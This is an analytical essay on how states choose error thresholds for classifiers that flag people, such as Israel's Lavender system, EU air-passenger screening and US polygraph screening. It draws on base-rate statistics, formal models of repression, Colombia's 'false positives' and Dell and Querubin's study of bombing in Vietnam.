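# How states decide how many innocent people an AI classifier may flag

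## Thresholds, false positives and political voice

Armies, police forces and immigration agencies use software to identify which people in a large population warrant action. The software may look for militants, wanted suspects, benefit fraud or airline passengers who might be planning a serious crime. It flags some innocent people and misses some of the people it is meant to find, and somebody in the agency has to choose how many mistakes to accept or leave the default setting in place. An official can face serious consequences for a wrong arrest when the people being scored have votes and lawyers. Often they have neither votes nor lawyers, because they are foreigners, subjects of a dictatorship or inhabitants of enemy territory. It is unclear what, if anything, limits the number of wrongly flagged people in those cases.

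### From data to a score

A classifier is software that sorts people into groups, such as militant or civilian, usually by giving each person a score. Engineers typically train it on records of known members of a group to identify the features they share. It then scores everyone else by how closely they resemble those members. Israel's Lavender system, for example, gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, according to Fortune (2024). A score of 80 means that a person resembles known militants more than someone with a score of 60 does, not that the person has an 80% chance of being a militant.

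The threshold is the score at or above which the agency flags a person for action. British police forces, for example, choose how closely a passing face must match a watchlist photograph before the camera system alerts an officer. A false positive is a person the classifier wrongly flags, and a false negative is a target it misses.

The simplest score is a count of matches. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) describes a system that checks each resident of a city against 1,000 suspicious attributes, such as places visited or payments made, and flags anyone who matches at least 15. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching any given attribute, so innocent people match five on average. The chance that an innocent person matches 15 or more is about 0.0226%, which comes to about 226 people in a city of a million innocents. The same formula (a Poisson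 distribution with a mean of five) gives about 32,000 wrongly flagged people at a threshold of 10, and most likely none at a threshold of 20. Adding attributes without raising the threshold increases the number of innocent people flagged, and with 2,000 attributes a threshold of 15 would flag more than 80,000.

Pollanen's model city has no guilty people, so it can't show how many of them a high threshold would miss. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) includes them in its example. The National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, wrote the report to assess lie-detector screening at the Department of Energy, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories. The council supposed that ten of 10,000 employees were spies, and that the test would rank a random spy above a random loyal employee nine times out of ten, which is better than it thought real polygraphs could do.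 A sensitive threshold flags 8 spies and 1,598 loyal employees, while a strict one flags 2 spies and 39 loyal employees. The strict threshold classifies over 99.5% of the staff correctly, even though it misses eight of the ten spies.

The National Research Council noted that adjusting a test's threshold to reduce one kind of error always increases the other, and only a better test reduces both. Statisticians show the options on a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of targets caught against the share of innocent people flagged at every possible threshold. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) says the choice of a point on that curve depends on the application. The council said that the choice rests on value judgments and that elected officials or their designees are the best people to make it.

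Sometimes nobody chooses a threshold. *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* (2026) distinguishes an evaluator who applies a fixed standard, and takes however many people meet it, from one who has a fixed number of places to fill and adjusts the threshold until they are full. In the second case, a quota larger than the number of real targets guarantees false positives. An agency that must produce 30,000 names from a population with 10,000 real targets will name at least 20,000 people who are not targets, however good its software is. These errors are part of error tolerance, the number or rate of false positives that those in charge accept, because whoever set the quota accepted them, perhaps without calculating how many there would be.

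### What a 1% error rate means

Suppose a classifier screens a million people, of whom 10,000 (1%) are real targets. If it catches 90% of the targets and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it flags 9,000 targets and 9,900 of the 990,000 innocent people, so about 52% of its flags are wrong.

Both percentages describe the same errors. The false positive rate is the share of all innocent people who are flagged, here 1%, so it measures an innocent resident's own risk. An officer looking at a flagged name needs the share of wrong flags, which statisticians call the false discovery rate. This is the share of flagged people who are innocent, here 52%.

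The base rate, meaning the share of real targets in the population, connects the two. If b is the base rate, h the share of targets caught and f the false positive rate, then

share of wrong flags = f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + hb].

Here is the same classifier, neither better nor worse, in four populations of a million:

| Base rate | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
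| 10% | 90,000 | 9,000 | 9% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 52% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 92% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 9,999 | 99% |

From the top of the table to the bottom, the number of wrong flags hardly changes, but the number of correct ones falls to almost none. The National Research Council found that the base rate mattered far more than either the threshold or the quality of the test. In its calculations, a person who fails a certain polygraph test has an 81% chance of being deceptive if the examinees are criminal suspects, half of whom are guilty, and a 0.4% chance if they are employees, one in a thousand of whom is guilty. Overall accuracy hides this effect. In the 1% row, the classifier classifies 98.9% of the population correctly, while a program that flagged nobody would classify 99% correctly.

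Governments use classifiers where base rates are very low. EU states screen air passengers' booking records for possible terrorists and serious criminals. Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar (2025), in *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance*, cite an estimate that this would produce 500,000 false positives a year even at 99.9% accuracy. According to *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court*, by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, the European Commission's own assessment found that five out of six people whom the automated analysis picked out were wrongly identified. The EU's top court repeated the figure. The directive behind the system requires criteria that keep wrong identifications "to a minimum" but, as Wernick and colleagues stress, does not address the base-rate problem. It relies on human review,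 in which a person checks a flag before the state acts on it. How much that helps depends on what the reviewer can find out. Doctors can screen with a crude test when they have a more accurate one to follow it, but the National Research Council observed that the polygraph has no such follow-up.

A "10% error rate" can therefore mean very different things. If it is the false positive rate, the list in the worked example contains 99,000 innocent people. If it is the share of flags that are wrong, the list contains 1,000 innocent people and 9,000 targets. If it is the share of targets missed, it doesn't measure how many innocent people are flagged. Reporters easily confuse these rates. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel using secret AI tech to target Palestinians* gives the Gaza system a 10% "false positive rate", though the figure is the share of flags that are wrong.

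Even a correctly labelled false positive rate may change when a classifier moves from the laboratory to the field. *Decision Models for Definition-Driven GitHub Actions Workflow Smell Detection* (2026) tests software that looks for flaws in programmers' automation files, a task unrelated to policing. The false positive rate rose from 9.47% on the benchmark to 14.86% on files reconstructed from the past. To know whether its own rate had changed in a similar way, an army or a police force would need representative data on its own population, which would require finding out afterwards who was innocent.

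### Between selective and indiscriminate

Scholars of civil war had terms for wrongly chosen victims long before software was involved. Kalyvas, in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War*, calls violence selective when its users intend to establish individual guilt, and indiscriminate when they instead target people by association, because of where they live or what group they belong to. One of his examples of indiscriminate violence is a German patrol in occupied Athens that arrested the first fifty people to walk down a street where a soldier had died, and shot them.

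Gutiérrez-Sanín and Wood (2017) complain in *What Should We Mean by "Pattern of Political Violence"?* that definitions "vary sharply". Cederman et al. (2020) use an intermediate category, "group-selective" violence, for states that single out an ethnic group but do not distinguish among its members.

A state that punishes only those who help the rebels gives people a reason to obey, because not helping keeps them safe. Punishing at random removes that reason. Kalyvas quotes a German report on the occupied Soviet Union in which the average citizen reasons that staying with the Germans means certain death and joining the partisans probably means survival. Kalyvas allows that random terror may still work for a dictator, since people under a dictatorship have no rival side to turn to.

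A classifier that wrongly flags many people falls somewhere between the two. It names individuals and gives each a score, but it selects them by their traits, so an innocent person who shares enough traits with real targets is flagged too. Those traits can be weak evidence. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes how the police data platform in Xinjiang, in western China, treated "haphazard and arbitrary identifiers of criminality, such as emotions" as grounds for suspicion.

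How close such a system comes to indiscriminate violence depends less than one might expect on the share of wrong flags. In the worked example, more than half the flags are wrong, but a real target runs a 90% risk of being flagged and an innocent person a 1% risk, so people can still greatly reduce their risk by not joining the militants. Now suppose that all 9,900 false positives fall on 30,000 innocent people who live in the militants' neighbourhoods or are related to them. Each of those 30,000 runs a 33% risk whatever they do, and the other 960,000 innocent people run none. The false positive rate is still 1%, but for the 30,000 this is guilt by association.

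Kalyvas thinks public perception is what counts in practice. An armed group can "pretend to be selective" by targeting isolated individuals more or less at random, and the pretence works as well as real selectivity as long as people believe it. A list of scored names seems well suited to this pretence, but whether the affected population believes it is an empirical question.

### Political voice

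Political voice is the power to make officials face consequences for a mistake. Its main channels are votes, courts, the press and foreign allies, and a person can have one of them without the others.

Elections protect people who can vote. *From Democracies to Autocracies* reports that Dutch developers testing a welfare-fraud classifier called SlimmeCheck found it more likely to wrongly flag applications from non-Dutch citizens, many of whom cannot vote in national elections. Courts can protect people who cannot vote, but only if someone brings a case. After the Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian rights group, challenged the screening of air passengers, the Court of Justice of the European Union limited it to what is strictly necessary and barred blanket screening of flights within the EU unless a state faces a real terrorist threat (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19*, 2022). The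 ruling reduced the number of people the system scores but set no numerical limit on how many of them it may wrongly flag.

The press can only punish errors it can see. *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (2025) models a regime that chooses, each time it represses an activist, whether to let the public find out. A regime with that option has less to fear from newspapers. Democracies also hide information. The accuracy of the EU passenger system, for example, is secret by law. Foreign allies matter most in war. Stanton argues in *Violence and Restraint in Civil War* that harming civilians does more damage to belligerents that depend on domestic or international constituencies, so people with no say at home may benefit when their rulers need a foreign government's support.

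Polygraph screening at the US Department of Energy is a case in which the people at risk of being flagged had considerable political voice. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, Congress kept widening the screening after a spy scandal in the late 1990s, until it covered an estimated 20,000 employees or more. Some of them were among the world's leading weapons scientists, and they objected loudly. In 2001 Congress ordered the programme to be reconsidered in light of the National Research Council's findings. In 2006, after further complaints from lawmakers, the department dropped routine screening and cut the number of employees subject to testing to between 2,000 and 2,500. The scientists' standing and the council's statistics both favoured less screening, so the episode doesn't show how much each mattered. But the council itself had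 counted the loss of valuable staff among the harms of a false positive, and a state doesn't have to consider that loss when it flags a stranger in an occupied city.

### Why not flag everyone?

Suppose the people being classified have no political voice and officials face no consequences for a wrong flag. In the worked example, the officials have already flagged 9,000 of the 10,000 targets. Lowering the threshold to the bottom of the scale would flag the last 1,000, along with 980,100 more innocent people. The usual formula for setting a threshold compares the harm of a wrong flag with the harm of a missed target, so if officials disregard harm to innocent people, the formula puts the threshold at the bottom of the scale.

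Kalyvas (2004), in *The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War*, finds that most armed actors that begin with indiscriminate violence eventually switch to selective violence. Something other than the victims' votes must be restraining them, and there are several possible explanations.

Several things besides domestic voters affect how many innocent people a state flags. Every flag uses up soldiers, cells or investigators' time, whether or not the person is guilty, although Kalyvas argues that indiscriminate violence takes far fewer resources because nobody has to find out who did what. Rulers also need to reward obedience, because if they punish the loyal along with the disloyal, the loyal have no reason to stay loyal. Subordinates who fill the lists may flag more innocent people to meet a quota, or fewer to protect a reputation for good work. Outside audiences, such as an ally that supplies the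 weapons, may object to deaths that domestic voters won't punish. Law matters too, above all Article 48 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and military objectives. The Lieber Institute points out that a false match from a recognition system directly puts compliance with that duty at risk.

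## Models of how a state weighs its errors

### The price of acting on a flag

A state that cared nothing for innocent people would still not flag everyone unless acting on a flag were free. Suppose an official is deciding whether to act against one person, who is a real target with probability p. Let F be what the state loses by acting against an innocent person, M what it loses by missing a real target, and k what each action costs, whoever the person turns out to be. Acting has an expected cost of k + (1 − p)F, and doing nothing has an expected cost of pM. Acting is therefore cheaper when

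p > (F + k) / (F + M).

If the state counts missing a target and harming an innocent person as equal losses of 100 (M = F = 100), and each action costs 20 (k = 20), the official acts only against people who are more than 60% likely to be guilty. If the state gives no weight to harming the innocent (F = 0), the threshold is k/M, so only the expense of acting protects innocent people. The threshold is then 20%, and it drops to 1% if the cost of each action falls from 20 to 1.

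How many people this affects depends on the classifier. Take the earlier population of a million with 10,000 real targets, and a classifier that ranks a random target above a random innocent person nine times out of ten. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the three thresholds give roughly these lists:

| Costs, with M = 100 | Act above | Targets flagged | Innocent people flagged |
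|---|---|---|---|
| F = 100, k = 20 | 60% | 320 | 120 |
| F = 0, k = 20 | 20% | 1,900 | 3,700 |
| F = 0, k = 1 | 1% | 8,200 | 181,000 |

When the state stops counting the victims, the number of innocent people flagged rises about thirtyfold. When action also becomes cheap, the number rises by a further factor of almost fifty. These multiples depend on invented values, but the example shows why it matters that automation lowers k by replacing the analysts who used to compile the list. The total saving depends on what follows the flag. A computer can refuse a visa at almost no cost, while a prison sentence still requires a cell and guards for years.

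A low threshold does not show that a state places no value on innocent people. A threshold of 20% also results from F = 100, k = 20 and M = 500, which describes a state that gives weight to harming the innocent but five times as much to missing a target. To tell whether a low threshold reflects indifference to innocent people or fear of missing a target, a researcher needs cases in which one of these values changes and the others stay fixed.

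F can also be above zero when the victims have no political voice. Shadmehr and Boleslavsky model a government that chooses between repressing a group of activists and conceding to them, while a bystander, who represents the general public, watches and decides whether to join the protest. The government's treatment of the activists may hurt the government because other people can respond by joining the protest.

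The formula makes some doubtful simplifications. It gives the first wrongful arrest the same weight as the ten-thousandth, although one well-publicised case can harm a government more than thousands of obscure ones. It requires a probability of guilt, but a classifier's raw score is not a probability. Most importantly, it assumes that the number of guilty people doesn't depend on how the state treats the innocent, and that the state is a single decision-maker.

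### A ruler who cannot read the public

*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) applies much the same reasoning to a ruler deciding whether to send out the security forces against the public as a whole. The ruler doesn't know whether he is popular. People cheer if he is, but they may also cheer out of fear if he isn't, and the more repressive the regime, the more likely that is. An opposition group sees the same cheering and decides whether to challenge him. It wins only if he is unpopular and has not sent out the security forces.

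A ruler who hears cheers but still expects a challenge can make two errors. He can mobilise against a threat that doesn't exist, which Gehlbach and colleagues call an error of commission, or fail to mobilise against a real one, an error of omission. Their example of the second is Nicolae Ceaușescu, the Romanian dictator, who was jeered when he expected applause from a crowd in Bucharest in late 1989 and was dead within four days. The model sets the value of staying in power at 1, and the ruler mobilises when the cost of doing so is lower than the probability that he is unpopular. This is the earlier cost formula with F = 0 and M = 1.

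Suppose a ruler initially thinks there is a 40% chance that he is popular. If people who dislike him would cheer a quarter of the time, then after hearing cheers he should think there is a 27% chance that he is unpopular. If they would cheer three quarters of the time, the chance is 53%. Repression makes people who dislike him more likely to cheer, so a more repressive ruler has more reason to doubt the applause. Gehlbach and colleagues also assume that repressive regimes can mobilise more cheaply because their forces are already on the payroll. For both reasons, very repressive rulers in the model mobilise even when the crowd cheers.

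Partly honest elections can relieve the problem, because a ruler who wins one can convince the opposition that a challenge would fail. In the model, this option widens the range of regimes in which a ruler does not need to mobilise.

The zero for F follows from the model's assumptions that mobilising always works and that a needless crackdown never makes a popular ruler unpopular. An error of commission therefore only wastes resources. The model also covers only the decision whether to crack down, so it doesn't predict who gets arrested.

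### Why punishing the innocent weakens deterrence

In a civil war, people decide whether to help the rebels partly by looking at what happens to neighbours who do and neighbours who don't, so the number of guilty people depends partly on whom the state punishes. Suppose the state punishes those who help with probability h and those who don't with probability f, and that a punished person loses D. Helping the rebels then adds D(h − f) to a person's expected losses, so the incentive to obey is proportional to h − f. If the state punishes everyone the classifier flags, h is the share of helpers it catches and f is its false positive rate. If the state punishes everybody, h and f are both 100%, and the incentive to obey is zero however severe the punishment. This arithmetic underlies Kalyvas's argument that violence deters only if it spares the innocent.

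The difference can even be negative. Insurgents hide among civilians, who often can't or won't point them out. Kalyvas (2006) calls this the identification problem in *A Theory of Irregular War I*, a chapter of *The Logic of Violence in Civil War*. He cites a CIA estimate that fewer than 1% of nearly two million small-unit operations in Vietnam between 1966 and 1968 made contact with the insurgents. Patrols can still find farmers when they can't find guerrillas. If the rebels also hide or protect the people who join them, h may fall below f, and every reprisal then gives people a reason to join. The German report on the occupied Soviet Union described such a case.

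The incentive to obey gives a state a reason not to flag all 990,000 innocent people, but it still allows a list on which 96% of the people are innocent. For the classifier in the table, h − f is 0.03 at the 60% threshold, 0.19 at the 20% threshold and 0.64 at the 1% threshold, which is the highest value it can reach. To maximise h − f, a state should keep lowering the threshold until the next person on the list is no more likely than the average resident to be a target. With a base rate of 1%, the state would then be acting against some people who are almost 99% likely to be innocent, and its list would include 181,000 innocent people.

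A tighter limit has to come from other effects of wrongful violence. Families of the innocent may take revenge, or people may stop noticing that an 82% risk is worse than an 18% one when soldiers are taking away so many neighbours who did nothing. Testing whether wrongful violence drives people to the other side requires wartime evidence, not algebra.

Kalyvas tries to explain why armies use indiscriminate violence even where it works against them. He considers incomplete data, ignorance, cost and institutional constraints, and puts most weight on cost, because indiscriminate violence needs no investigation. He expects it where one side is far stronger, where resources and information are scarce, and more often early in a war than late.

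Information is scarce early on because, in Kalyvas's account, civilians cooperate with whoever controls the area, including by naming names. A British military attaché in Greece reported in February 1949 that villagers were surly when government troops first arrived, but began to help, especially with intelligence, once they realised the troops meant to stay. An army that doesn't yet control a district thus has the worst information just when it has the most enemies there. A classifier fed with phone records could weaken the link between control and information, since it produces names without any villager's help.

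Some theorists dispute that indiscriminate repression is mainly a mistake or a stopgap. In *Preventive Indiscriminate Repression*, Sun studies autocrats who use it to prevent an opposition from mobilising, and finds it most likely when they lack the money to buy support with patronage. Sun includes nonlethal tactics that are hard for outsiders to observe, which may partly explain why the conclusion differs from that of research on wartime killing.

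### When the aim is to remove people

Deterrence works only if people stay where they are and change their behaviour. If the state wants them to leave, the difference between h and f stops mattering. A resident who is thinking of leaving compares the risk of staying with the risk elsewhere. Each attack on an innocent neighbour makes staying look more dangerous, so false positives help a state that wants to empty a district.

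Forced resettlement goes further, because the state moves everyone and doesn't need to know who is guilty. Kalyvas lists many cases, including Turkey's evacuation of 1,779 villages and hamlets during its war with Kurdish insurgents in the 1990s. In Vietnam, forced evacuation turned many resentful peasants into Vietcong sympathisers and brought some Vietcong organisers into the government's own camps. But the camps never became a serious security problem, because the government controlled them and sympathy didn't turn into help for the rebels. Resettlement is expensive, and Kalyvas finds that mainly rich or foreign-backed governments use it. The price of acting limits the state here, as it does in the cost formula when F is zero.

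A dictator can also remove people by killing or imprisoning them. Gregory, Schröder and Sonin (2007), in *Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen*, built a model of this to explain Stalin's mass terror. A democratic politician adjusts policy to suit the voters, while their dictator adjusts the population to suit the policy. The model uses these quantities:

- α is the share of the population who are enemies of the regime.
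- θ is the largest share of enemies the regime can survive. Above it, a revolt succeeds.
- ρ is the probability that the secret police label a given person correctly, whether as an enemy or as a "passive" citizen who poses no threat.
- PPV, short for positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled as enemies who really are enemies. It equals one minus the share of wrong flags.
- m* is the share of the whole population that the dictator must eliminate to be safe.

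The police correctly label ρα of the population as enemies and wrongly label (1 − ρ)(1 − α), so

PPV = ρα / [ρα + (1 − ρ)(1 − α)].

If the dictator eliminates a share m of the population, all of them labelled as enemies, then α − PPV × m real enemies remain in a population that has shrunk to 1 − m. He is safe once enemies make up no more than θ of those left. Setting the remaining share equal to θ and solving for m gives

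m* = (α − θ) / (PPV − θ).

Suppose 10% of the population are enemies and the regime can survive 8%. The dictator only needs to bring the share down by two percentage points, but the toll depends heavily on how well the police can tell people apart:

| ρ | Share of labels that are right (PPV) | Population eliminated (m*) | Innocent share of those eliminated | Innocent victims per million residents |
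|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 31% | 8.8% | 69% | 60,800 |
| 0.95 | 68% | 3.3% | 32% | 10,700 |
| 1.00 | 100% | 2.2% | 0% | 0 |

Poor information raises the total number of victims as well as the share who are innocent. When only three in ten victims are real enemies, the dictator has to eliminate many more people to remove the same number of enemies. An insecure dictator also eliminates more people. If the regime could survive only 7% enemies, m* at ρ = 0.80 would be 12.6%, which is more people than there are enemies in the whole country. The model doesn't assume that the dictator is paranoid or miscalculates. *Rational dictators and the killing of innocents* (Gregory, Schröder and Sonin, 2011), the published version, concludes that a rational dictator with poor information will knowingly kill and imprison people who are not his enemies.

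As the table shows, better information reduces the number of innocent victims if the dictator has already decided on repression. But he also chooses whether to repress at all or to hold elections and risk losing them, and Gregory and colleagues show that repression becomes more attractive as ρ rises or as the cost of eliminating each person falls. A more accurate secret police can therefore increase the number of innocent victims. For example, a dictator might prefer holding elections to paying for the elimination of more than 5% of the population. At ρ = 0.80 he would have to eliminate 8.8%, so he holds elections and nobody dies. At ρ = 0.95 he would have to eliminate 3.3%, so he chooses repression, and 10,700 innocent people per million are among the victims.

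#### How well the elimination model holds up

Its weakest assumption is probably that eliminating people creates no new enemies. Gregory and colleagues acknowledge that they leave this out, and a small change to their formula shows how much depends on it. Suppose each innocent person eliminated turns x others into enemies. The formula becomes

m* = (α − θ) / [PPV − θ − x(1 − PPV)].

At ρ = 0.80, if five innocent victims create one new enemy (x = 0.2), the dictator must eliminate 22% of the population instead of 8.8%. If three innocent victims create one, no amount of killing is enough, because repression creates enemies faster than it removes them. At ρ = 0.95, this does not happen until each innocent victim creates nearly two new enemies. A dictator with good information can therefore survive errors that would ruin one with bad information, and how many errors either can survive depends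 on x, which the original model sets to zero.

Stalin seems to have worried about that number. Gregory and colleagues point out that he would have publicised the arrests if he had wanted to frighten people into obedience. Instead, the police made arrests at night and told the relatives of executed prisoners that they had received prison sentences. Such secrecy is better suited to removing people than to deterring them, and it also keeps x low.

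The formula also fails to cap m* at the share of people the police label. With α = 0.10 and ρ = 0.80, the police label 26% of the population as enemies. If the regime could survive at most 2% enemies, m* would be 27.8%, so the dictator would run out of labelled people before he was safe.

To compare their model with history, Gregory and colleagues set the 1930 campaign against kulaks, the better-off peasants, beside the mass operations of 1937–38, whose first quotas were more than four times as large. Police could recognise a kulak by his land and livestock, whereas the 1937 order listed vague categories such as "socially dangerous elements". The toll was higher when the information was worse, as the model predicts. But Stalin also had a firmer grip on power in 1937, which in the model should have reduced the toll. Gregory and colleagues reply that he saw more enemies by then, and that this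 and the poorer information outweighed his greater security. The working paper describes 1937 as a period of high insecurity in one passage and of greater security in another. With only three campaigns to compare and three quantities that nobody can measure directly, almost any pattern would fit the model. Gregory and colleagues claim only that the record is consistent with it.

In the third campaign, the "national operations" against Poles, Germans and other minorities, Gregory and colleagues rate the quality of information as extremely high because Soviet passports recorded nationality. That is true only if being Polish makes someone an enemy, since a passport was terrible evidence of whether a person would actually spy for Poland. They deliberately accept the dictator's definition of an enemy because they want to explain his choices, but this means a ruler can eliminate false positives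 on paper by widening the definition. Even by the dictator's definition, the police made many errors. In the Perm region, they arrested 4,142 people in the German operation, of whom only 390 were later shown to be German.

### Officers with goals of their own

Gregory and colleagues also write that their model "rules out principal-agent conflicts", meaning conflicts between the person who gives the orders and the people who carry them out. But the people who carry out a campaign have their own incentives. If an officer earns a bonus for every enemy captured and nobody checks who the captives were, the probability that a person is guilty doesn't affect the officer's decision to capture them. The officer acts whenever the bonus is worth more than the effort, and the easiest person to capture may well be innocent.

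Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues (2020), in *The Perils of High-Powered Incentives*, model this and test it on Colombia, where President Álvaro Uribe's government rewarded soldiers for killing left-wing guerrillas between 2003 and 2008. In the model, an officer divides effort between finding real guerrillas and killing civilians whom the unit then passes off as guerrillas. How easily the officer can earn the reward by killing civilians depends on the local courts. Suppose, for illustration, that a reported kill is worth 10 to the officer unless it is exposed as fake, in which case the officer loses 100. If courts expose 5% of fakes, faking a kill brings an average gain of 4.5. If they expose 10%, it brings an average loss of 1. But if the government then doubles the reward to 20, faking brings an average gain of 8, so stronger rewards can cancel out the effect of better courts.

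Colombians call the murdered civilians "false positives", and the United Nations estimates that there may have been as many as 5,000. Acemoglu and colleagues used records for 2000 to 2010 that a Jesuit organisation had compiled from clergy and news reports. During the reward period, these murders rose most where courts were weak and where colonels commanded more of the brigades. Colonels had more to gain than generals, because promotion from colonel to general is difficult in the Colombian army. Killings of real guerrillas fell over the same years, so the murders are hard to explain as a by-product of heavier fighting. Where colonels commanded more of the brigades, the courts also got worse and security didn't noticeably improve. In the model, officers who benefit from false positives have a reason to undermine the courts.

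Acemoglu and colleagues don't claim that their estimates prove cause and effect, since something else may have changed in the same places at the same time. But they found no sign of diverging trends before the rewards began, and the differences between places disappeared after 2008, when the press exposed the killings. The soldiers also usually knew whom they were killing, so a more accurate classifier would have made no difference to an officer who was faking the result.

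*Preventive Repression* (Dragu and Przeworski, 2018) examines a different conflict, between a ruler and the security agency that is supposed to stop opponents from organising. The agency can enrich itself through "politics", using its influence to take a larger share of what the ruler gains from power, or through "corruption", extracting money in ways that cost the ruler nothing directly. In the model, both sides do better and the ruler is more likely to survive when politics is the agency's only option, because opportunities for corruption distort the agency's incentive to prevent threats.

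Dragu and Przeworski study the ruler's survival, so predicting what happens to innocent people from their result takes an extra step. A plausible step is that an agency that profits from its targets has a reason to choose rich ones over dangerous ones. Gregory and colleagues report that officers in Stalin's police picked out victims with large apartments, which the police then took over. For similar reasons, a big budget is a poor guide to what a security service can do. In the model in *Strength in Numbers?*, higher spending goes with lower repressive capacity when corruption and other problems of control get worse.

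Agents can also do less than the ruler wants. Gehlbach and colleagues cite several models, including Tyson's (2018), in which rulers have to compensate the people who carry out repression, which raises k. *The Punisher's Dilemma* (de Mesquita, Myatt and colleagues, 2023) adds that when punishing is expensive, a government is less willing to repress a large resistance, which can encourage citizens to join one. *Functionaries of Repression* (2025) describes bureaucrats who disagree with the regime or answer to local constituents, and who can defy orders because they know more than their superiors about which protests the state can control. In October 1989, local offices of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, ignored an order from its head to begin planned mass arrests.

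An official of that kind gives weight to harming innocent people even if the ruler doesn't, and so brings some F back into a decision from which the ruler had removed it. Software that compiles the list is not influenced by neighbours or bonuses. Replacing officials with it would remove both the officer who pads the list to earn a reward and the one who quietly leaves names off. Which loss matters more depends on how the state had been paying and supervising its officials.

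## Wartime studies of whether hitting the wrong people backfires

Villagers in South Vietnam could not vote in American elections or sue the US Air Force. So if killing innocent villagers hurt the United States, much of the harm had to come on the battlefield, through new recruits for the enemy or fewer informants for the government. Such a backlash would raise F in the cost formula.

Backlash is hard to measure because armies bomb the places where rebels are already strong. If a village is full of rebels six months after an air strike, the strike may have created them, or they may have been the reason for it. Researchers therefore look for cases where chance partly determined which places were bombed.

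### A security score for every hamlet

The closest historical match to a modern classifier is probably the Hamlet Evaluation System, which the United States and South Vietnam started in 1967 to track security in the countryside. At first, American district advisers graded each hamlet from A to E based on their own impressions. Two studies in 1968 found that the grades didn't always match conditions on the ground, so the United States hired a defence consulting firm to design a more objective system.

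*Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin 2017) explains how the new version worked. American advisers and South Vietnamese officials answered 169 questions about a hamlet's security, politics and economy. A mainframe computer turned most of the answers into 19 partial scores, each running from 1 (very insecure) to 5 (very secure). For each partial score, the computer first treated all five security levels as equally likely. It then adjusted the probabilities after every answer, using a table of how often that answer would be expected for hamlets at each level, and calculated the average level implied by the final probabilities. It rounded the 19 results to whole numbers and combined them by fixed rules into one overall score. Military planners saw only the overall score.

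The tables were largely guesswork. The designers had asked field officers to estimate the odds, and the officers disagreed widely, so the designers threw out the extreme estimates and averaged the rest.

Planners used the score, along with factors such as troop positions and enemy movements, to decide where to send air strikes. More than half of the air attacks in South Vietnam did not respond to real-time intelligence, and commanders had a quota of flights to allocate in advance. In a typical month, about 5% of the hamlets that had barely earned an A had bombs or shells land near them, compared with about 10% of those that had barely missed one. At the other end of the scale, the figures were about 55% for hamlets that had barely earned a D and nearly 75% for those that had barely missed one.

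The US Hamlet Evaluation System scored places, while the separate Phoenix Program kept lists of individual suspects. Everyone in a hamlet shared one score, so a low score exposed guerrillas, their opponents and small children to the same bombs. In Kalyvas's terms, such bombing was indiscriminate violence, however carefully the hamlets were chosen.

### What the rounding makes it possible to measure

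Suppose the overall score depended on only two partial scores. A hamlet with 4.70 and 4.49 gets a 5 and a 4 after rounding. The combining rule averages these and rounds down, so the overall score is 4. A hamlet with 4.70 and 4.50 gets two 5s and an overall score of 5. The two hamlets are practically identical, but the first looked less secure to a planner and was more likely to be bombed. If the hamlets in many such pairs later fare differently, the score is the likely cause.

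Dell and Querubin compared about 12,200 hamlets close to the rounding points. Nobody had saved the unrounded scores, so they recalculated them from old data tapes and from probability tables they found in uncatalogued documents at Fort McNair, an army base. Before the scores came out, hamlets just below a rounding point had similar records of bombing and insurgency to those just above. Afterwards, until the Americans withdrew, the share of months with bombing or shelling nearby was 4.4 percentage points higher in the hamlets just below, compared with an average of 26%.

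To get from there to the effect of bombing, they in effect divided the gap in an outcome by the gap in bombing. Hamlets just below a rounding point were roughly 4.5 points more likely to have an active squad of local guerrillas. One extra point of bombing therefore went with about one extra point of guerrilla activity, and going from no bombing to the average amount would add 27 points. They calculated the other effects in the same way:

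| Outcome | Average | Effect of average bombing, compared with none |
|---|---|---|
| Local guerrilla squad active | 38% | +27 points |
| Viet Cong political branch active | 25% | +25 points |
| Armed Viet Cong present | 19% | +15 points |
| Viet Cong attack during the month | 16% | +9 points |
| Local government collects taxes | 70% | −25 points |
| All village committee posts filled | 84% | −21 points |
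| Access to a primary school | 88% | −16 points |
| Households active in non-communist civic groups | 29% | −13 points |

The guerrilla squads consisted of part-time fighters from the village, so bombing seems to have turned villagers into insurgents, not just attracted fighters from elsewhere. Dell and Querubin found no clear effect on population growth, although some American strategists had hoped bombing would drive peasants into the cities, where the government could control them.

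The estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for guerrilla squads runs from about 5 to 49 points, and the results for attacks and civic groups narrowly miss statistical significance. But their direction is consistent, and two checks make it more believable. During a 1969 trial, when nobody passed the computer's scores on to planners, hamlets on either side of the rounding points were bombed about equally. In separate opinion surveys by Vietnamese interviewers, people in hamlets just below a rounding point also reported more Viet Cong terrorism.

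The method would fail if the score affected hamlets other than through bombing, for example if low scores also brought in ground troops. Dell and Querubin found no immediate difference in troop operations, naval attacks, local militias or development teams. But their measure of bombing includes artillery fire, so the results describe heavy firepower in general.

The estimates apply to hamlets that planners bombed because of a low score, not to important targets that they would have bombed at any score because they had detailed intelligence. The study is unusually relevant to setting a threshold because lowering a threshold adds the cases with the weakest evidence. It shows that bombing on weak evidence backfired. Its main limitation here is that a bomb could kill guerrillas and bystanders together, so the study does not show how much backlash each innocent death caused.

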